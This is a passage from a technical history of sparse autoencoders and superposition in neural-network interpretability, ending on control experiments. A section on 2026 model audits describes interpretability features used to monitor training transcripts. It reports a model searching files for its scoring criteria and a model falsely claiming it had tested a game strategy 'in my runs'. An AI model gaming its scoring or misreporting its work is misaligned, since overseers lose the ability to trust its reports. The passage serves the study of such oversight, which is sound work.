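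These networks had twice as many neurons as features, whereas the superposition hypothesis concerns networks with fewer neurons than features. A language model could need an enormous layer to have a neuron for every feature. Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce the computation needed for wider layers by making them sparse, but their simple attempts raised the loss considerably. According to Bricken and colleagues, later work on more realistic tasks suggested that the equal losses were specific to this task.

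### One active neuron at a time

Brian Chen at Anthropic trained language models with activations so sparse that typically only one neuron fired at a time. Features can't share a combination of neurons when only one is firing, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

The reason is the one in the example of a single neuron and four exclusive features, where serving two features instead of one lowers the loss from about 0.8 to 0.7. The calculation extends to n equally common features. If an on-or-off neuron fires for k of them, the model has to guess among k tokens when it fires and among n − k when it doesn't:

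loss = (k/n) ln k + ((n − k)/n) ln(n − k)

The loss is lowest when the neuron fires for half the features. With 100 features, the loss is 4.55 if the neuron fires for one feature and 3.91 if it fires for 50. A polysemantic neuron therefore has a larger advantage with 100 features than with four.

The result depends on how the loss measures errors. Language models train on the logarithm of the probability they give to the correct token. If they trained on the squared error of the probabilities, the loss in this example would be (n − 2)/n for every k from 1 to n − 1, and a monosemantic neuron would not increase it. This may partly explain why Jermyn and colleagues, who used squared error, could get monosemantic neurons without increasing the loss. A sparse autoencoder also trains on squared error, so this argument against sparse language models doesn't apply to it.

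Chen and Chris Olah describe stranger cases in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). In one sparse model, a neuron responded to "it's", to "and/" and to "many of" or "some of", and no other neuron fired to distinguish the three. The model could still distinguish them through its residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output. They then trained a model without this route. One of its neurons fired weakly for personal pronouns and strongly for the "m" of "diplomacy". The model predicted words such as "was" and "had" after a weak firing and "acy" after a strong one.

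An output layer can easily read such a code. Suppose that activations of 1, 2 and 3 stand for features A, B and C, and the output layer computes the scores x, 3x − 3 and 5x − 8 from the activation x.

| Activation x | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 7 |

The correct feature always has the highest score, and multiplying all the scores by 100 makes the model almost certain of it. But this breaks the linear representation hypothesis, because what the neuron represents depends on how strongly it fires. Chen and Olah thought this encoding would be even harder to work with than superposition.

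Bricken and colleagues at first expected networks without superposition to be possible but to perform badly. They were willing to accept this because even a poor model with clean neurons would be useful for research. After these experiments, they decided the approach was not viable for language models at all. Their argument is strong against forcing sparse activations under the usual loss, but weaker against other changes to the architecture, such as the mixture-of-experts models that *Toy Models of Superposition* had suggested.

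### Conjecture's test with known features

Three Conjecture researchers, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, tested a sparse autoencoder on artificial data in December 2022. They chose 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space to represent features, and generated activation vectors as sparse sums of them. Some features were more common than others, and their probabilities of being active were correlated. They then trained the autoencoder on the vectors without giving it the directions.

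Because they knew the true directions g, they could measure how well the learned directions d matched them:

recovery score = average over all g of the highest cos(g, d) among all d

This is the "mean max cosine similarity". It is 1 if every true direction exactly matches a learned one, and leftover learned directions don't lower it.

The autoencoder recovered the directions almost completely when the weight λ of the L1 penalty was between about 0.03 and 0.3. It also worked with up to eight times as many learned features as true ones. Conjecture reported "slight surprise", because an autoencoder could plausibly have reconstructed the vectors well from the wrong directions. It did so when the penalty was too small, so a low reconstruction error doesn't show that the features are right. A textbook already contained a proof that minimising the L1 norm can recover true features, but the researchers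 and others they had spoken to had not been confident that such a simple network would do so.

Nobody knows the true directions in a real network, so the team looked for indirect signs of success. In the toy data, some learned features never activated, or "died", when the dictionary was too large or the penalty too high. The losses also levelled off over the best range of penalties. The third sign was agreement between dictionaries of different sizes. The team reasoned that correct dictionaries should contain the same features, whereas incorrect ones could differ in many ways.

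None of these signs was clear in a six-layer language model with a 256-entry residual stream. Even the largest dictionaries had no dead features in the layer Conjecture examined most closely, no penalty was clearly best, and dictionaries of different sizes often contained quite different features. Conjecture tentatively estimated that the model had over 100,000 features in superposition. At that rate, decoding a large model might take more compute than training it. Conjecture wrote that building models without superposition looked "increasingly attractive", although Anthropic would soon abandon that approach.

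Sharkey later commented that the autoencoders had probably been trained too little and that he regretted publishing the estimate of 100,000. He also pointed out that the team had mistakenly divided the L1 penalty in the loss by the number of learned features, which weakened the penalty as the dictionary grew and made the right settings harder to find. The large estimate and the discouraging cost it implied therefore came partly from poor training.

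A much smaller model gave better results. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge used a language model with a 16-entry residual stream and 64 neurons in the layer they studied. *Minor sparse coding update* dates this work mainly to January and February 2023. *A small update to the sparse coding interim research report* says the plots now looked much more like those for the toy data. The team very tentatively estimated that the layer had 512 to 1,024 features, about 600 of them easy to label. *Replication Conjecture's sparse coding in small transformers* reports the same core results, including many more consistent features than dimensions, for a model with a 32-entry residual stream.

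### Cunningham and colleagues: a comparison with other methods

Some of the people who replicated Conjecture's results went on to study larger models under Sharkey's supervision. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues mainly studied the residual streams of two Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They trained each autoencoder in under an hour on a single GPU.

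They measured interpretability with an automated method from OpenAI. GPT-4 reads passages on which a feature is active and writes a description of the feature. GPT-3.5 then uses that description to predict the feature's activations on other passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. The first five features in one dictionary, listed in arbitrary order, scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The highest-scoring feature was described as "the number '5'" together with personal names and some nouns, so a good score doesn't guarantee that a feature has a single meaning.

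*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* compared 150 learned features per layer with single entries of the residual stream, random directions and two standard methods: principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, and independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent components. The learned features scored far higher in the early layers. By layer 4 they scored about the same as independent component analysis, and in the last layer they had almost no advantage. The scoring method may partly explain this, because features in late layers often make most sense in terms of the next token, and GPT-4 was given only the text that activated them. A preliminary post, *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, had already compared the method with a range of baselines.

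The sparse autoencoder's higher interpretability scores are better evidence for sparsity than for superposition. Dictionaries with fewer features than the residual stream has dimensions were about as interpretable as larger ones, although they reconstructed the vectors less accurately. A method that finds sparse, readable directions can therefore beat the alternatives even if the features don't outnumber the dimensions.

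Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether the features affect the model's output. They used sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", where the model should answer "Bob". They ran a second version with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob", and copied the strengths of chosen features from that run into the original. Shifting the output towards "Vanessa" by a given amount took fewer changes with learned features than with principal components. A dictionary trained without the L1 penalty did not have this advantage, which again suggests that the advantage comes from sparsity.

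The autoencoder's reconstruction lost a lot of information. Substituting it for one layer's activations in the smaller model raised perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, from 25 to 40. The trade-off between sparsity and accuracy was smooth. A sharp bend would have suggested a natural number of active features, and the researchers took its absence as some evidence that there is no single correct decomposition.

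### Towards Monosemanticity

Anthropic's work on dictionary learning started with small networks that classify handwritten digits. They had only 16 to 64 neurons per layer, and nobody had explained how they worked. The learned features matched particular ways of drawing a digit, such as one style of 0, but they could have been just clusters of similar images. Accurate reconstruction required either nearly as many features as there were images or many features active at once. As with the Pythia models, the reconstruction error curve had no bend to indicate the right number of features. The team could not settle the question and moved on to language models.

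In a comment on the December report, an Anthropic researcher told Conjecture that Anthropic was working on very similar methods. In May 2023, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* included a note called "Attacking Superposition with Dictionary Learning". *Towards Monosemanticity* followed in October.

Bricken and colleagues studied a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons. They chose it because small dictionaries might cover most of its features, and because each feature has a nearly linear effect on the scores of possible next tokens. They could therefore check what a feature does as well as what activates it. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors, and examined one with 4,096 features in detail.

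One of the autoencoder's features responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens, but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature is active and 98 per cent of those on which it is strongly active. When the team fixed the feature at its maximum while the model was continuing a list of numbers, the output changed to Arabic script. The team also searched the top 20 examples for every neuron and found only one containing Arabic, so someone studying only neurons would have missed this feature.

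The team picked that case because it was easy to check. To judge typical features, Adam Jermyn, who had also written the earlier paper on monosemantic toy models, rated 412 samples from 162 features and neurons without knowing which kind he was rating. The samples came from the whole range of activations, which avoids the flaw in the SoLU test. On a scale from 0 to 14, the median was 12 for learned features and 0 for neurons, meaning that Jermyn could not guess what the median neuron represented. Relying on a single rater who is also an author is not ideal, but a test using the language model Claude gave a similar result. Given a description of a feature or neuron and a list of tokens, Claude predicted which tokens it made more likely. The predictions were right 74 per cent of the time for features and 58 per cent for neurons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

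They also trained a second transformer on the same data from a different random start. The median correlation between a learned feature and its closest match in the other model was 0.72, against 0.46 for neurons. Each feature had 4,096 possible matches and each neuron only 512, which somewhat favours the features. The matches also don't show whether the features come from the models or from their shared training data, a question later control experiments examined.

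Replacing the layer's activations with the reconstruction preserved 79 per cent of the layer's contribution to reducing the loss. A dictionary with 131,072 features preserved 94.5 per cent. Both figures make the reconstruction look better than it is, because the baseline is a model with the whole layer switched off. Bricken and colleagues note that a new transformer with a much smaller layer could do about as well by this measure.

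### Why not a stronger method?

K-SVD and other dictionary-learning algorithms had been available for years, and they are better than a sparse autoencoder at finding the sparsest explanation of a vector. Bricken and colleagues tried several but had serious problems with overfitting, where a method fits the particular vectors in its sample instead of patterns that recur. An autoencoder can also handle billions of vectors much more easily, because after training it computes all the strengths for a new vector in one step, while the older methods have to search for them.

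They also worried that a classic method might be "too strong". In the example of three features in a plane, a simple readout with ReLU lost the weaker of two active features, while minimising the L1 norm recovered it. If the network reads its activations with something like the simple readout, it can't use the weaker feature, and a tool that reports that feature is describing information that has no effect on what the network does next. Finding the sparsest exact solution can take an impractical amount of computation, and a network certainly isn't doing that between layers. A sparse autoencoder has nearly the same structure as an MLP layer, so it should have about the same ability to separate features.

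This concern was a reasonable basis for choosing a method, but it was not an experimental finding. In a deeper network, several later layers might together recover what one readout misses. The autoencoder could also be too limited to find some features that the network uses.

### What the concept supplied and what only trial could supply

The superposition hypothesis gave these researchers a reason to look for far more directions than dimensions. In 2015, Faruqui and colleagues had used overcomplete vectors, with ten times as many entries as the originals, because they worked well. Bricken and colleagues went up to 256 times. Sparsity had been a way to make vectors readable, but under the hypothesis it also made it possible to recover the features at all. The worry about strong methods comes from the hypothesis too, since it matters only if the aim is to find features that the network itself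 uses.

Conjecture and Anthropic also used the concept to make test data. Both built artificial vectors with overlapping features and checked whether their autoencoders found those features. Bricken and colleagues call such tests crucial to their early progress. They learned from the tests, for example, that the autoencoder needs to subtract a constant vector from its input.

The theory had not predicted how much data would be needed. "Towards Monosemanticity" used 8 billion training vectors, because more data made the features noticeably sharper and rare features require many examples. The researchers also found no formula for identifying the best dictionary. They hoped it would be the one that describes the data with the least total information, but this measure didn't track how interpretable the features were. They relied instead on the reconstruction error, how often each feature fired,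 and inspection of the features themselves.

Dead features show how toy data could mislead researchers. In Conjecture's toy experiments, they appeared when the dictionary was larger than necessary, so they looked like a useful sign that it was too large. But when Cunningham and colleagues trained dictionaries with twice as many features as neurons on MLP layers, sometimes fewer than half the features were active enough to score. By Conjecture's rule, those layers would have had fewer features than neurons. Bricken and colleagues found that reviving dead features during training lowered the loss and made more features interpretable, so the training process was at fault.

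Anthropic's team revived dead features by "resampling" them. At four points in training, they looked for features that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps. They pointed each one at an input that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly, and made its encoder weights small so that it would fire only weakly at first. Even so, each round caused a sudden jump in the loss. In January 2024 Anthropic announced a better method, "ghost grads", which adds a term to the loss to push dead features towards whatever the live ones fail to reconstruct, but by March the team had changed its mind about this method too.

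The L1 penalty makes the autoencoder underestimate the strength of features, even when it has found the right direction. A reader of the Conjecture report worked this out by hand. If a feature's true strength is 2 and the loss for a guess s is (2 − s)² + s, the best guess is 1.5.

### Feature splitting

The most important surprise was that larger dictionaries split features into finer ones. The dictionary with 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The dictionary with 4,096 had three, and one with 16,384 had many more. Of the three, one responded mainly to letters and another to digits. The team didn't understand the third until they decoded its examples and found ordinary text. In one of the larger dictionaries, over a hundred features responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts, such as physics or mathematics.

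*Softmax Linear Units* had hinted at this in June 2022. It mentions "neuron splitting", in which a neuron for hexadecimal numbers in a small model corresponds to several neurons in a larger one, each for a particular character. The toy models published three months later had nothing similar.

Bricken and colleagues concluded that the theory based on toy models was missing something crucial. In the toy models, features spread out roughly evenly, and those that tended to occur together were either perpendicular or merged into one. In the language model, related features were distinct but pointed in similar directions, forming tight clusters.

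The team thinks the main reason is the features' effect on the output. Each feature in the toy model had its own output, so slightly activating the wrong feature always produced an error. In a language model, the base64 features for letters and digits make almost the same next tokens more likely. If one slightly activates the other, the effect on the output is mostly correct anyway, so there is little pressure to keep the two apart. The toy models had included features that occur together but not features that share an effect.

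Some of the splitting may come from the autoencoder. Suppose the model represents "the" and "physics" along two perpendicular directions, and both features have strength 1. An autoencoder with a separate direction for each has an L1 penalty of 2. A single direction for "the in physics", halfway between them, can reconstruct the same vector with strength √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41. The penalty therefore favours a combined feature even if the model represents the two separately. Bricken and colleagues accept this possibility but suspect that the model also uses some combined features itself. Separate features for "the" and "physics" could only add their effects on the next token, while a combined feature would let the model predict the nouns that follow "the" in physics more precisely.

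Splitting also raises a problem for the hypothesis, which is a claim about how many features there are. Bricken and colleagues suggest that there may be a fixed set of true features, which small dictionaries capture coarsely. They also consider that some features may form continuous families instead of separate directions. A larger dictionary could then keep dividing such a family indefinitely, and there might be no correct number of features to find.

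## Scaling to frontier models: what engineering added from 2024 to 2026

Researchers had not settled whether there is a correct number of features to find, but the more pressing question was whether sparse autoencoders would work on a model that the public used. *Towards Monosemanticity* had studied a one-layer transformer. Between May and August 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each trained sparse autoencoders on much larger models.

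### Three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

*Scaling Monosemanticity* applied the method to the version of Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic's customers were using at the time. The team took activation vectors from the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract features, and trained three dictionaries on them, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. The reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activation vectors.

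The dictionaries contained features much more abstract than the Arabic script feature of the year before. One feature fires when a program refers to a misspelt variable, in Python, C or Scheme, but not when the same misspelling appears in an English sentence. It also fires on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions. The team then held this feature at chosen values, a technique called steering. With the feature at three times its normal maximum, Sonnet reported an error in correct code. With the feature at a large negative value, Sonnet responded to a program with a real bug by giving the output that the corrected program would have produced.

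Another feature fires on functions that add numbers, including one that only calls another function that adds. The team switched it on while Sonnet was reading a function that multiplies 1 by 2. Sonnet answered 3 and explained that the function returns a sum. This is good evidence that the model uses the feature, because the team had interpreted the feature from the text that activates it and predicted the effect of switching it on in different code.

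Because these examples were chosen, the team also compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons, using Claude 3 Opus to describe each one and predict its activations on new text. The features were significantly more interpretable on average. They were also not just copies of neurons, since for 82 per cent of the features examined, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

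A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. The feature was also the most active one on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. The team found it harder to measure how often a feature stays inactive when its concept is present.

The dictionaries were also incomplete. Sonnet could list every London borough, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60 per cent of them. The team checked hundreds of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and found that a concept's frequency largely determines whether it has a feature. A dictionary with N working features has an even chance of including a concept that occurs slightly less than once in N tokens. By this rule, finding a feature for something mentioned once in a billion tokens takes about a billion working features.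 Because Sonnet and the autoencoders learned from similar text, the rule might describe which concepts Sonnet represents, or only which ones the autoencoders had enough examples to learn.

When a dictionary lacks a feature for a concept, other features may still capture it in combination. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. Features also continued to split as dictionaries grew, with no sign of a natural stopping point. One San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest.

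### Shrinkage and three ways to remove it

A reader of the Conjecture report had worked out that the L1 penalty shrinks a feature from 2 to 1.5. More generally, if the directions are perpendicular, the penalty subtracts the same λ/2 from every active feature and sets any feature weaker than that to zero. Lowering λ reduces the error but lets in more weak activations.

Researchers at Google DeepMind led by Senthooran Rajamanoharan published a "gated" autoencoder in April 2024. One part of its encoder determines whether a feature is active, and another estimates how strongly. The sparsity penalty applies only to the first part, so it no longer lowers the estimates.

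In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used a simpler remedy, Makhzani and Frey's 2013 idea of keeping only the k largest activations. This function, called TopK, needs no penalty, so training minimises only the reconstruction error. It also lets researchers choose the number of active features directly instead of searching for the right λ.

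TopK keeps the same number of features for every input, simple or complicated. JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan's group published in July 2024, gives each feature its own learned threshold, leaves strengths above it unchanged, and sets the rest to zero. Its penalty counts the active features instead of adding up their strengths. The table shows how the methods treat two inputs with four possible features each.

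| True strengths | ReLU with L1 penalty, λ = 1 | TopK, k = 2 | JumpReLU, threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 0.4, 0.2 | 2.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 3, 1, 0, 0 | 3, 1, 0, 0 |
| 3, 2, 1, 0.2 | 2.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0 | 3, 2, 0, 0 | 3, 2, 1, 0 |

In OpenAI's comparison, TopK reconstructed activation vectors more accurately than ReLU at the same sparsity and about as well as the gated version. Its lead over ReLU grew with the size of the dictionary. But Gao and colleagues point out that a meaningless dictionary can also score well on this measure. With an unlimited number of directions, an autoencoder could give every activation vector its own direction and reconstruct each one perfectly with a single active feature.

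### Dead features

Dead features became a serious problem at this scale. In the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, 2 per cent of the features in the smallest, 35 per cent in the middle one and 65 per cent in the largest never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens. The largest dictionary therefore had only about 12 million working features.

OpenAI found that up to 90 per cent of features could die if nothing was done, so it made two changes. It started the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each feature initially reads from the same direction it writes to. It also added a loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct what the live ones miss, which resembles the "ghost grads" Anthropic had announced and then abandoned a few months earlier. With both changes, only 7 per cent of the features in OpenAI's largest dictionary were dead. That dictionary had half as many features as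 Anthropic's largest but more live ones, about 15 million.

Theory informed some of the fixes, and experiments informed others. A short calculation predicts that L1 penalties cause shrinkage, an effect statisticians had known about since the 1990s. The fixes for dead features came from experiments, as the history of ghost grads suggests. The only part of the superposition hypothesis that any of the fixes needed was its assumption that features are sparse. The hypothesis mattered mainly as a reason to make the dictionaries so large.

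### What the GPT-4 dictionary left out

OpenAI trained its largest dictionary, which had 16 million features, on activation vectors from 40 billion tokens. The vectors came from GPT-4's residual stream, five-sixths of the way through the model. Gabriel Goh, who had run K-SVD on thought vectors in 2016, was one of the researchers.

To judge the reconstruction, the team substituted it for the real activation vectors while GPT-4 predicted text. On the measure that Bricken and colleagues had used, it preserved 98.2 per cent of the layer's contribution. But the baseline here, a model with its residual stream set to zero, is even easier to beat than theirs because it can hardly predict anything. OpenAI therefore also estimated that training a language model to predict text as well as GPT-4 did with the reconstruction would take about 10 per cent of the computing power used to train GPT-4. This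 second figure gives a better idea of how much the dictionary missed.

The team also checked how well the best single feature predicted each of 61 properties they expected a language model to represent, such as the sentiment of a text. Larger dictionaries generally did better. But like a probe, this test only covers properties someone has already thought of.

Automated descriptions had a different weakness, because the scoring did little to penalise descriptions that were too broad. One feature fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but the description "stop" still scored highly. This error becomes more common as dictionaries grow and features become more specific, so high scores for large dictionaries may overstate how well anyone understands them.

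### Scaling laws for autoencoders

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to small training runs, that predicts how well a larger run will perform. Language model developers had used such formulas for years to divide compute between model size and training data. In 2024, interpretability researchers did the same for autoencoders, dividing compute between more features and more training steps.

Anthropic's team found that the lowest loss they could reach fell as a power law with the computing budget, and they used this trend to plan the 34-million-feature run. They had no direct measure of a dictionary's quality, so they used the training loss instead. Dictionaries with a low loss also tended to have interpretable features, but the team had little confidence that the loss was the best choice.

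OpenAI fitted a formula for the reconstruction error from the number of features n and the number k active at once:

L(n, k) = exp(α + βₖ ln k + βₙ ln n + γ ln k ln n) + exp(ζ + η ln k)

An error of 1 is what you would get by always guessing the average activation vector. Only the first term depends on the dictionary size n, and it shrinks as n grows. With OpenAI's values for GPT-4 and 32 active features, the formula gives an error of about 0.36 for a million features, 0.30 for 16 million, and 0.20 for an infinitely large dictionary.

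Allowing more active features lowers this floor, so part of it comes from the limit on k. Gao and colleagues had not expected a floor, and suggest that the activation vectors may also contain other kinds of structure or noise. The formula doesn't distinguish between these. If much of the remainder has structure that isn't a sparse sum of directions, the linear representation hypothesis is incomplete for GPT-4, and a bigger dictionary won't fix that.

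Scaling laws also suggest how much computation a complete list of features would take. Anthropic's team assumed that an autoencoder must see each feature a fixed number of times to learn it. On that assumption, the data needed grows in proportion to the number of features, N. Computation is proportional to features multiplied by training steps, so it grows as N². Going from 12 million working features to a billion would take roughly 7,000 times as much computation.

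OpenAI's measurements were more encouraging. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed to finish training grew only as the number of features to the power 0.65, so ten times as many features took about 45 times as much computation. The team noted that this trend must eventually end, because each feature would receive almost no training examples. They also found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error. Elhage and colleagues had hoped in 2022 for a complete list of features, but this was still far out of reach.

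### Open collections

Few researchers outside the large companies could afford such runs. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released Gemma Scope, a set of JumpReLU autoencoders for every layer of Google's open Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and for selected layers of the 27-billion-parameter version. In October 2024, a mostly Chinese academic team published Llama Scope, a set of 256 autoencoders covering every layer of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model.

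Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), released in December 2025, covers all layers of the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It also includes versions for chat models, whereas the first Gemma Scope concentrated on models that only continue text.

| Model studied | Where | Learned features per dictionary | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Middle of the residual stream | 1, 4 and 34 million | ReLU with L1 penalty |
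| GPT-4 | Five-sixths of the way through | Up to 16 million | TopK |
| Gemma 2 | Every layer of two models, selected layers of a third | About 16,000 to 1 million | JumpReLU |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Every layer | About 33,000 and 131,000 | Variant of TopK |

The newer Gemma autoencoders also use "Matryoshka" training, named after Russian nesting dolls, which according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page helps them detect more useful concepts. A small group of features must reconstruct the activation vector by itself, then a larger group that includes the first must do the same, and so on. The early features therefore have to stay general, while later ones can be specific. The method is meant to counter feature splitting, in which a large dictionary can replace a broad feature with several narrower ones. Matryoshka training provides several levels of detail at once, but it doesn't establish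 which level, if any, the model itself uses.

### From a list of features to a trace of a computation

A list of active features doesn't show which ones matter for the answer. *Scaling Monosemanticity* includes an early attempt to find out. In one test, Sonnet had to continue a passage in which John says he wants to be alone and the next sentence begins "John feels". The team estimated how much each feature favoured "sad" over "happy":

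attribution = strength of the feature × (its direction · g)

Here g is the gradient, which gives how much the gap between the two words' scores changes when each entry of the activation vector changes slightly. This approximation had a correlation of 0.8 with the effect of actually switching features off.

Of the two highest-ranked features, one responds to someone wanting time alone and was active from the word "alone" onwards. The other responds to sadness and grief and was active on "John feels". So by the middle of the network, Sonnet had begun to infer John's mood, although the passage doesn't mention it. Ranking by activation strength alone would have put less useful features near the top, such as one for the "be" in "want to be".

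This shows which features at one layer affect the answer, but not how one feature leads to another. Between layers, information passes through MLP neurons that respond nonlinearly to many features at once. A transcoder gets around this by imitating the MLP layer. Like a sparse autoencoder, it has a wide, mostly inactive middle, but it predicts the layer's output from its input x:

MLP(x) ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

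Each dᵢ is now a vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. If a later feature j reads the stream along the direction eⱼ, feature i contributes fᵢ(x) × (eⱼ · dᵢ) to the input of feature j. Because eⱼ · dᵢ is the same for every input x, researchers can calculate the connection from the weights. Olah and colleagues wanted to do this with neurons in 2020, but polysemantic neurons made it difficult.

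In March 2025, Anthropic published two papers, *Circuit Tracing* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, that used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature can write to all later layers. For individual prompts, the researchers drew attribution graphs, with active features as points and their contributions to one another as arrows. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to activate features that promote the answer "Austin". A weaker route led directly from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", which showed that the intermediate step affected the answer.

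The graph describes the substitute network with transcoders in it, and that network makes errors of its own. The graph also takes as given the model's attention patterns, which determine what information moves between words. The researchers said their graphs gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even so, the Dallas experiment tests a whole chain of reasoning, which is more demanding than showing that one feature can steer the output.

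### Learned features in the audits of 2026

By early 2026, Anthropic was using learned features to help examine models before release. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's safety tests, lists sparse autoencoder features and attribution graphs among the company's practical tools for investigating behaviour.

The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a larger operation. Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, then used pairs of contrasting texts to find features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and cheating on a task's scoring. The team regularly sampled transcripts from the model's training and flagged those on which a feature was more active than on 99 per cent of a reference set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and removed irrelevant ones, and people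 read the most worrying ones.

In one flagged transcript, a feature labelled "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched the computer's files for the criteria for its score. In another, the model had no tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. A feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active, although the missing tool was the developers' mistake and emptying the files was a valid solution.

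The method is good at choosing which transcripts people should read. Readers then judge the behaviour from the transcript, so a wrong feature label wastes some of their time but doesn't determine their verdict. Bad transcripts that no feature flagged are a harder problem, because nobody can count them. Anthropic also had to remove cases where the model was only reading or writing fiction about deception, a confusion that *Scaling Monosemanticity* had warned about two years earlier.

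Steering Mythos Preview gave less consistent results than steering with the Golden Gate Bridge feature had. Some features were active when the model broke rules, and strengthening them made the bad behaviour more likely in some situations. In others, it made the model more cautious, apparently by drawing attention to the violation. Even when a feature has a clear meaning and affects behaviour, its label can therefore be a poor guide to the effect of strengthening it.

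### Tools that do without a dictionary

Newer methods have since taken over part of this work. One reason, according to Anthropic's announcement of *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is that sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs produce complicated outputs that "don't speak for themselves". A trained researcher still has to interpret them.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses two copies of the language model instead. The first turns an activation vector into a written description, and the second reconstructs the vector from that description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. This is still an autoencoder, but with a paragraph of text in place of the sparse list of strengths.

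The section on model internals in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, relies on this method. In one example, an early version of the model had rewritten the computer opponent in a browser game and told the user that the new strategy won "in my runs", though it had no way to run the game. The descriptions of its activation vectors at those words included "never actually ran it in the session". A dictionary might have flagged the passage with a deception feature, but that wouldn't have shown what was false.

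Readable sentences can also mislead. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training does not directly reward true descriptions, and Anthropic warns in the Mythos Preview card that the descriptions may contain invented details. Training could even lead the two copies to use wording that helps reconstruction but is wrong when read as English. A learned feature is less descriptive, but researchers can compare its numerical value across millions of transcripts. The game example is convincing mainly because the transcript shows that the model had no way to run code.

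Anthropic also uses the Jacobian lens to read out the concepts a model represents at intermediate layers. The lens estimates how small changes to the activation vector affect what comes later, and averages this over many positions in a text. In October 2026, Anthropic described an improved version that discards positions where the estimate is too noisy.

These methods don't need a list of features. The Jacobian lens is still linear, but a natural language autoencoder doesn't assume that features are directions or that they are sparse, so it would work just as well if the superposition hypothesis were false. It is the first leading tool for reading activation vectors since 2022 that doesn't depend on superposition, the concept that made sparse autoencoders popular.

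The laboratories' priorities have also changed. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* states that the team has given less priority to fundamental research on tools like sparse autoencoders, even as it released its most comprehensive set of them. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) states that Anthropic's team had shifted over the previous year from fully decomposing models to work that could help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is urgency, since newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down and reading their output therefore reveals less.

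Some researchers now question whether networks needed untangling. Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. He blames flaws in the network's architecture and weak tools for reading it. He reports that ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, make at least 99 per cent of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret.

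In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) extend the case to language models. They found that the models' MLP neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely. If this holds up, researchers could trace many computations through the model's own neurons instead of a transcoder's features. But the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 describe the residual stream, which has no neurons.

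## Controls and baselines: does the instrument's success confirm the concept?

The readable features that sparse autoencoders find support the superposition hypothesis only if the autoencoders would probably have failed on a network that worked some other way. Researchers often treat these features as evidence for superposition because, if a network stores many sparse features along overlapping directions, a tool built to find such directions should succeed, and sparse autoencoders do.

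There is now some evidence of four problems that would undermine the inference from the autoencoders' success to superposition. Autoencoders may find equally readable features in an untrained network, and each run may produce a different list of features. Simpler methods may be more useful, and autoencoders may miss features that researchers planted in artificial data. The size of a dictionary doesn't support the inference either, because the researcher chooses it. As Shi and colleagues note, the Gemma Scope release included a warning that 30 million learned features would not show that a model has 30 million features.

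### Networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They did the same for copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of about the same size, and for the models before training. As a further control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, so that a repeated word had a different input each time.

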